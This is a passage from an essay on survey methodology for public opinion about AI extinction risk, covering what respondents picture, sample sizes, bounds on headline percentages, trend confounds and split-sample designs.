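| When a scenario first appears | Probe 3 | Probe 1 (film), probe 3 (power grid) |
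| Picture | Social decline | Misaligned agent, with film imagery |

The nurse and the electrician each gave their more informative answer at the third probe. If a survey had asked only what the question meant, a coder would probably have filed the nurse's "AI will take over" under AI takeover. The electrician would have counted as someone who fears film robots if the survey had asked only for the first thought.

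The electrician may have made up the power grid story at the third probe because the interviewer seemed to want one. Researchers should publish two sets of totals, one based on the first probe and one on the first three. The first will miss people who had a scenario in mind but didn't describe it at first, while the second will include some who invented one during the interview. Two people should also code the interviews independently. They would probably disagree most about "neither", since another coder might say that the nurse's bank was misusing AI.

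### How many people to interview

Suppose the researchers expect about 30% of people to have a particular picture and want to know the share to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. Under simple random sampling, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, they need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 323.$$

The main argument for using a chatbot despite its faults is the number of interviews, about 320 compared with 5 to 15 in an ordinary round. A human interviewer could first talk to 15 people to find out whether the probes make sense and whether the codes leave anything out, before the chatbot interviews the rest.

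A real survey would need more than 323 people. Online panels aren't simple random samples, and adjusting their results to match the population makes them less precise. If each interview gave only two-thirds as much information as one from a random sample, the researchers would need about 485 people. They would also need more people to estimate the share among those who are concerned. If 45% were concerned, as in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, they would need about 720 respondents to get 323 concerned ones.

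Researchers also have to choose whom to interview. An AI company could easily question thousands of its own chatbot's users, but they would not represent the public well. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used them.

Fake or careless responses could distort estimates of rare pictures. If 5% of the 323 pictured a misaligned agent, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points, so the true share would probably lie between 3% and 7%. Fake or careless respondents make up a similar share of most online panels, which *Support for Violence in the U.S.* puts at 4% to 7%, citing earlier research by Pew. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that the usual checks, such as removing people who finish too fast or always choose the same option, miss most of them. Few careless respondents would describe a misaligned agent by accident,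 but some people might paste in a chatbot's answer, which could describe one very well. Blocking pasted text, as Cheng and colleagues did in their survey, would make that harder.

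## How much different interpretations could change a headline percentage

Without interviews like these, nobody can say how many of the 46% in YouGov's poll were concerned about the danger that people usually quote the figure for. We can still work out how far off the figure could be. This also helps in judging a common objection to polls about AI extinction, which has three steps:

1. People quote the headline number as the share of the public worried about a given outcome, such as AI systems escaping human control and killing everyone.
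2. Some of the respondents it counts had another outcome in mind.
3. So the share worried about the given outcome is unknown.

### How well the three steps hold up

The objection's first step is true of some people who quote the polls but not all. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* presents YouGov's results as concern about extinction, which is what YouGov asked about, and makes no claim about misaligned agents. It does describe the respondents as "concerned" or "very concerned", although the lower of the two options was "somewhat concerned". The objection is stronger against anyone who quotes the same 46% as the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI.

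A headline percentage can also lead readers to think the public is more emotionally caught up in the issue than it is, as Rethink Priorities warned in 2023. In its poll that April, an estimated 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

The best measurement of the second step comes from a question about AI's benefits. Second Raven's newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes an October 2025 survey in which 500 American adults said whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of when they answered.

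| What people considered | Share of sample | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI's effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

The gap in agreement between the two groups is 31 points, far too large to be chance even with only about 180 people in the smaller group. But Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. Nearly a third of those who considered society still agreed. People who already disliked AI may also have been more likely to bring up society when the interviewer asked them to explain their answers, in which case their opinion influenced what they said they were thinking about.

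A pollster's wording can also affect what people picture. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, and 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm, and suggested that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine a hostile machine. The answer options also contributed to the difference. Rethink Priorities offered more options between "good" and "harm", and only 19% of its respondents chose the middle one, compared with 46% of Monmouth's. That 27-point gap accounts for most of the 39-point difference in optimism.

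The third step doesn't quite follow from the other two. A woman who pictured terrorists when she ticked "very concerned" may be just as worried about a misaligned agent that didn't come to mind. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who fear AI becoming uncontrollable also tend to be more concerned about misinformation, and that such concerns are closely linked among people who see AI as a risk. So what people pictured is only a rough guide to what worries them. Even if the exact share is unknown, some values can be ruled out.

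### The least and the most it could be

Call the share of people who say they are concerned $H$, and the share who understand the question as intended $m$. We want to know what share is in both groups. Suppose that $H$ is 46% and $m$ is 70%. Out of 100 people, 30 then have some other picture or none. If all 30 of them are concerned, they account for 30 of the 46 concerned people, and the other 16 must have understood the question as intended. There can't be fewer than 16. At the other extreme, none of the 30 is concerned, and all 46 understood the question as intended. In general,

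$$\max(0,\; H + m - 1) \;\le\; \text{share in both groups} \;\le\; \min(H,\; m).$$

The table applies this to YouGov's 46%. The values of $m$ are invented because nobody has measured it. The last column shows what the share would be if people were equally likely to be concerned regardless of what they pictured.

| Understood as intended ($m$) | Least | Most | If equally likely to be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
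| 90% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| 70% | 16% | 46% | 32% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% | 23% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 14% |

The minimum stays at zero until more than 54% of people understand the question as intended. At 54% or below, the headline number alone can't rule out that everyone who was concerned had something else in mind.

The extremes are unlikely, though. The share could be as low as 16% when $m$ is 70% only if everyone with another picture, or no picture at all, were concerned, compared with just 23% of those who understood the question. Second Raven's interviews found a very large difference between two groups, and the figures there were 62% and 31%. If people who misunderstood the extinction question were twice as likely to be concerned as people who understood it, the share would be about 25%.

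### When a trend misleads

Suppose that everyone pictures either a misaligned agent or film robots. Of those who picture a misaligned agent, 60% are concerned. Of those who picture film robots, 30% are, because many of them find the idea silly. At first, 40% of the public picture a misaligned agent, and a few years later 60% do.

$$0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 42\%$$

$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 48\%$$

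The headline percentage rises by six points, even though people who picture any given kind of AI are exactly as likely to be concerned as before. A newspaper would probably report that Americans had become more afraid of AI, though the rise came from a change in the kind of AI they pictured.

A headline percentage can also stay the same while concern rises. Suppose the share of the public picturing a misaligned agent falls back from 60% to 40%, while concern rises by six points in both groups, to 66% among people who picture a misaligned agent and 36% among everyone else. The headline number stays at 48%, so someone looking only at that number would miss the increase.

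Second Raven expects something like this to happen to opinion on AI's benefits as more people come across AI in hiring, policing and elections and start to think about society. If the share who consider society grew from 36% to 60%, and the newcomers answered like the people already in that group, agreement would fall from about 51% to 43%. The assumption about newcomers is a big one, since people who start thinking about society because of a news story may be less critical of AI than people who have always done so.

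The change in the invented example may not be a mistake. Someone who used to think of film robots and now thinks of a system like those that broke into real organisations' computers in July 2026 has learned something, and her answer should perhaps change. In that case, the headline number correctly shows that more people are concerned. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that people have become more worried about the same danger.

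### Why trends may be safe anyway

If the same people misread a question in the same way each time, the effect cancels out when we compare two years. For example, if 10% of the public always tick "somewhat concerned" because they are thinking of their jobs, they raise the headline number by ten points every year without affecting the change between years. This is a good argument for repeating a flawed question instead of improving it, and the Existential Risk Observatory relies on similar reasoning when it trusts its trend more than any single result.

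Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also call for regular surveys that keep their questions the same. But they don't argue that misreadings stay constant, and their description of AI as a "fast-moving and shape-shifting topic" is a reason to doubt it. In a 2018 survey, people gave similar answers about which products used such technology whether the question used "AI", "robots" or both. Dreksler and colleagues expect this overlap between the terms to change as more people use tools like ChatGPT.

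Interpretations probably stay much the same over short periods, such as the week between YouGov's two polls in April 2023, but this is less safe to assume over several years. YouGov's figure rose from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in the spring of 2026. With a 30-point gap between two pictures, as in the invented example, a change in what people picture could explain the whole rise only if 30% of the public had moved from the less worrying picture to the more worrying one in about 16 months. That seems too many, but a smaller shift could easily account for two or three of the nine points.

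The period since the summer of 2026 is harder to judge, because the break-ins may have changed what people picture and how worried they are at the same time. Even before then, Jerusalem Demsas, the editor-in-chief of The Argument, said when discussing the magazine's poll with Jain that the public was forming its opinions on AI in real time and "nothing is stable". Even if pollsters keep the wording the same, what people mean by "AI" can change.

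### How far "extinction" limits what people picture

Another reply is that a question about human extinction leaves people little room for different interpretations. People asked about the "risks" of AI can answer with scams, laziness or the environment. The boundaries between smaller disasters are also unclear, so a pollster who asked about a "catastrophe" would find it hard to say which answers counted. Extinction has a clear meaning, even if some people don't use the word that way.

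Tim van Erven objected that AI Impacts' question named no mechanism. Katja Grace replied in Scientific American that different concerns add up to a reason for care. Someone who sees a 3% chance that terrorists will end humanity with AI and a 2% chance that a misaligned agent will, without counting any future twice, should answer 5%. How strong this reply is depends on what the person quoting the number wants to show. A government deciding whether the danger deserves attention needs the total.

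If the given outcome is extinction by any route, then people who picture terrorists, film robots or a misaligned agent have all understood the question, and only those who picture job loss, social decline or nothing have not. That makes $m$ larger and the range narrower. Suppose that 30% of the public picture a misaligned agent, 50% picture some other way for AI to kill everyone, and 20% picture something milder or nothing. Then at least 26% of the public both understood the question and are concerned about extinction. But the minimum share concerned about misaligned agents is still zero.

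So the word helps people who quote the number for extinction in general, but does little for those who quote it for one cause. It also doesn't exclude respondents who have no picture in mind. Some of them will choose a "don't know" option if there is one, as in YouGov's surveys, but Dreksler and colleagues report that only 11% of the questions in a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023 had one.

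### Wanting regulation whatever they picture

Some advocates care less about what people picture than about what they will support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) treats loss of control of AI and human extinction as serious dangers and supports policies to reduce them, but it argues that campaigners can build demand for those policies through everyday worries about work, relationships and mental health. On this view, people worried about their jobs and people worried about a misaligned agent can vote for the same law.

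There is good evidence that support for regulation doesn't depend on one particular worry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, and so did people who knew more about it. Neither occupation nor political ideology made a difference. The lack of difference between occupations suggests that fear for one's own job isn't the main reason people want regulation.

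In the April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who thought extinction from AI more likely tended to favour it more, but this link was not robust. The link was clearer for a pause in some AI research, which 51% supported, and people who expected more harm in general were also more likely to support a pause. That makes sense, because an agency that checks products can satisfy someone who wants them to be safer, while a pause appeals more to people who fear what companies might build next.

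"Regulation" has the same problem as "extinction", because people can agree that AI needs regulating and want different rules. Dreksler and colleagues review studies in which people who worry that machines will replace them at work tend to be more supportive of unemployment benefits and compensation for lost jobs, which would not stop a misaligned agent. In a 2021 survey covered by the same review, slightly under half of Americans supported government regulation for most specific uses of AI, but a majority supported it for autonomous weapons. Demsas made a similar point about the voters in The Argument's poll who would support a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. She said it depended on whether they had in mind $15,000 or $50,000 for everyone.

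The reply also weakens the case for using the extinction figure. If people want AI regulated whatever they picture, campaigners can quote the 70% who want an agency instead of the 46%. The extinction figure would still matter to anyone arguing for measures aimed specifically at extinction, such as a limit on how capable AI systems may become, but for those measures, what people pictured does matter.

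### Misreadings that lower the number

Misreadings can lower concern as well as inflate it, although people who raise the objection usually assume only the latter. Misreadings may have lowered concern among the people in Rethink Priorities' study who rejected the extinction statement because they were thinking of the AI they already used.

To allow for this, we have to ask a different question, namely what share would be concerned if everyone understood the question as intended. Suppose again that $H$ is 46% and $m$ is 70%, and that people who already understood the question would give the same answer as before. We don't know what the other 30% would say. If all of them were concerned only because of their misreading, the true share is 16%. If none of them were concerned but all would be after a proper explanation, it is

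$$46\% + 30\% = 76\%.$$

The headline number could be 30 points too high or too low. With $m$ at 30%, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose 12 people in 100 are concerned only because they pictured losing their jobs, and another 12 are unconcerned only because they pictured a chatbot. The headline percentage would be right, even though 24 people would change their answers if they understood the question. The percentage for any group in which one error was more common than the other would still be wrong. For instance, young people who use chatbots all day might make the second error more often than their grandparents.

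Some people may also understand the question and hide their concern. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. Asked what share of the population believed this, respondents guessed 18% on average. The higher figure may reflect hidden concern, because people who fear looking unhinged may admit to an opinion more readily when they can attribute it to others. But respondents may just have overestimated how common the belief was, and Rethink Priorities couldn't tell which explanation was right.

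A pollster could estimate the overall effect of misreadings, without interviewing respondents about how they read the question, by splitting a sample in half. One half would answer YouGov's question as it stands, and the other would answer a version that describes the intended danger in a sentence or two. If 46% of the first half and 40% of the second were concerned, misreadings would seem to add about six points on balance. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points. The description might frighten or reassure people, which is the problem Conrad and Schober saw with defining terms in attitude questions. Using two or three descriptions, written by people who disagree about the danger, would show how much the result depended on who wrote them.
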